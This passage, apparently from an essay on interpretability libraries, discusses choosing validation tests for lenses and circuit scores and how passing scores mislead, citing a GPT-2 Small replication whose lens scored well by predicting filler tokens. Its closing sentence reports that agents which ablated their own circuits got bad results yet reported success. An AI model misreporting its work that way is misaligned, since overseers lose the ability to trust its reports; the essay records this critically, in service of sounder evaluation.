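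A default test can also be the wrong one. Next-token agreement suits the tuned lens, but *The Jacobian lens* points out that the Jacobian lens has a different goal, so a library shouldn't score every lens on next-token agreement. Circuit scores have a similar problem because they depend on the kind of ablation. Poché and colleagues warn that similar attribution scores from different methods can mean different things, and advise users to compare several methods.

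The swap test in the illustration suits the claim that a model uses a particular intermediate concept. It would be pointless for somebody using a lens to detect prompt injections, because they need to count the detector's mistakes on new examples. The library should therefore prompt the user to state their claim and record which test it ran.

That leaves most of the work with the user, who still has to write 100 questions with known intermediate steps. A library could save some of this work by including the prompts Anthropic published and running them whenever someone fits a new lens. This would test the lens in general, but a researcher with a new claim, for example about how a model handles refusals, would still need new prompts.

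### When a pass means little

A good score can be misleading, and people may treat a passed test as a guarantee. *J-Lens*, a replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small, found that the lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers. When only the largest 1% of the values in its matrix were kept, it won at 7 of the 11. But its top five words at each point were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different words ever came first across 60 prompts. The altered lens was more or less ignoring the text, and it scored well because filler is so common.

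A library that returned only "passed" would have hidden this. Returning the answers and readouts makes it easier to notice, if someone reads them. For the same reason, a result should give the swap and control counts separately instead of combining them into one score. In the table above, the difference between swap and control is close to zero for both the second and third outcomes, but they call for different next steps.

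Poché and colleagues advise users to treat explanations as "diagnostic evidence rather than ground truth" and to support them with further tests. People who haven't read the paper will miss that advice, but they would see a label on a chart. It is uncertain whether they would act on it, since the agents that ablated their own circuits got bad results and reported success anyway.
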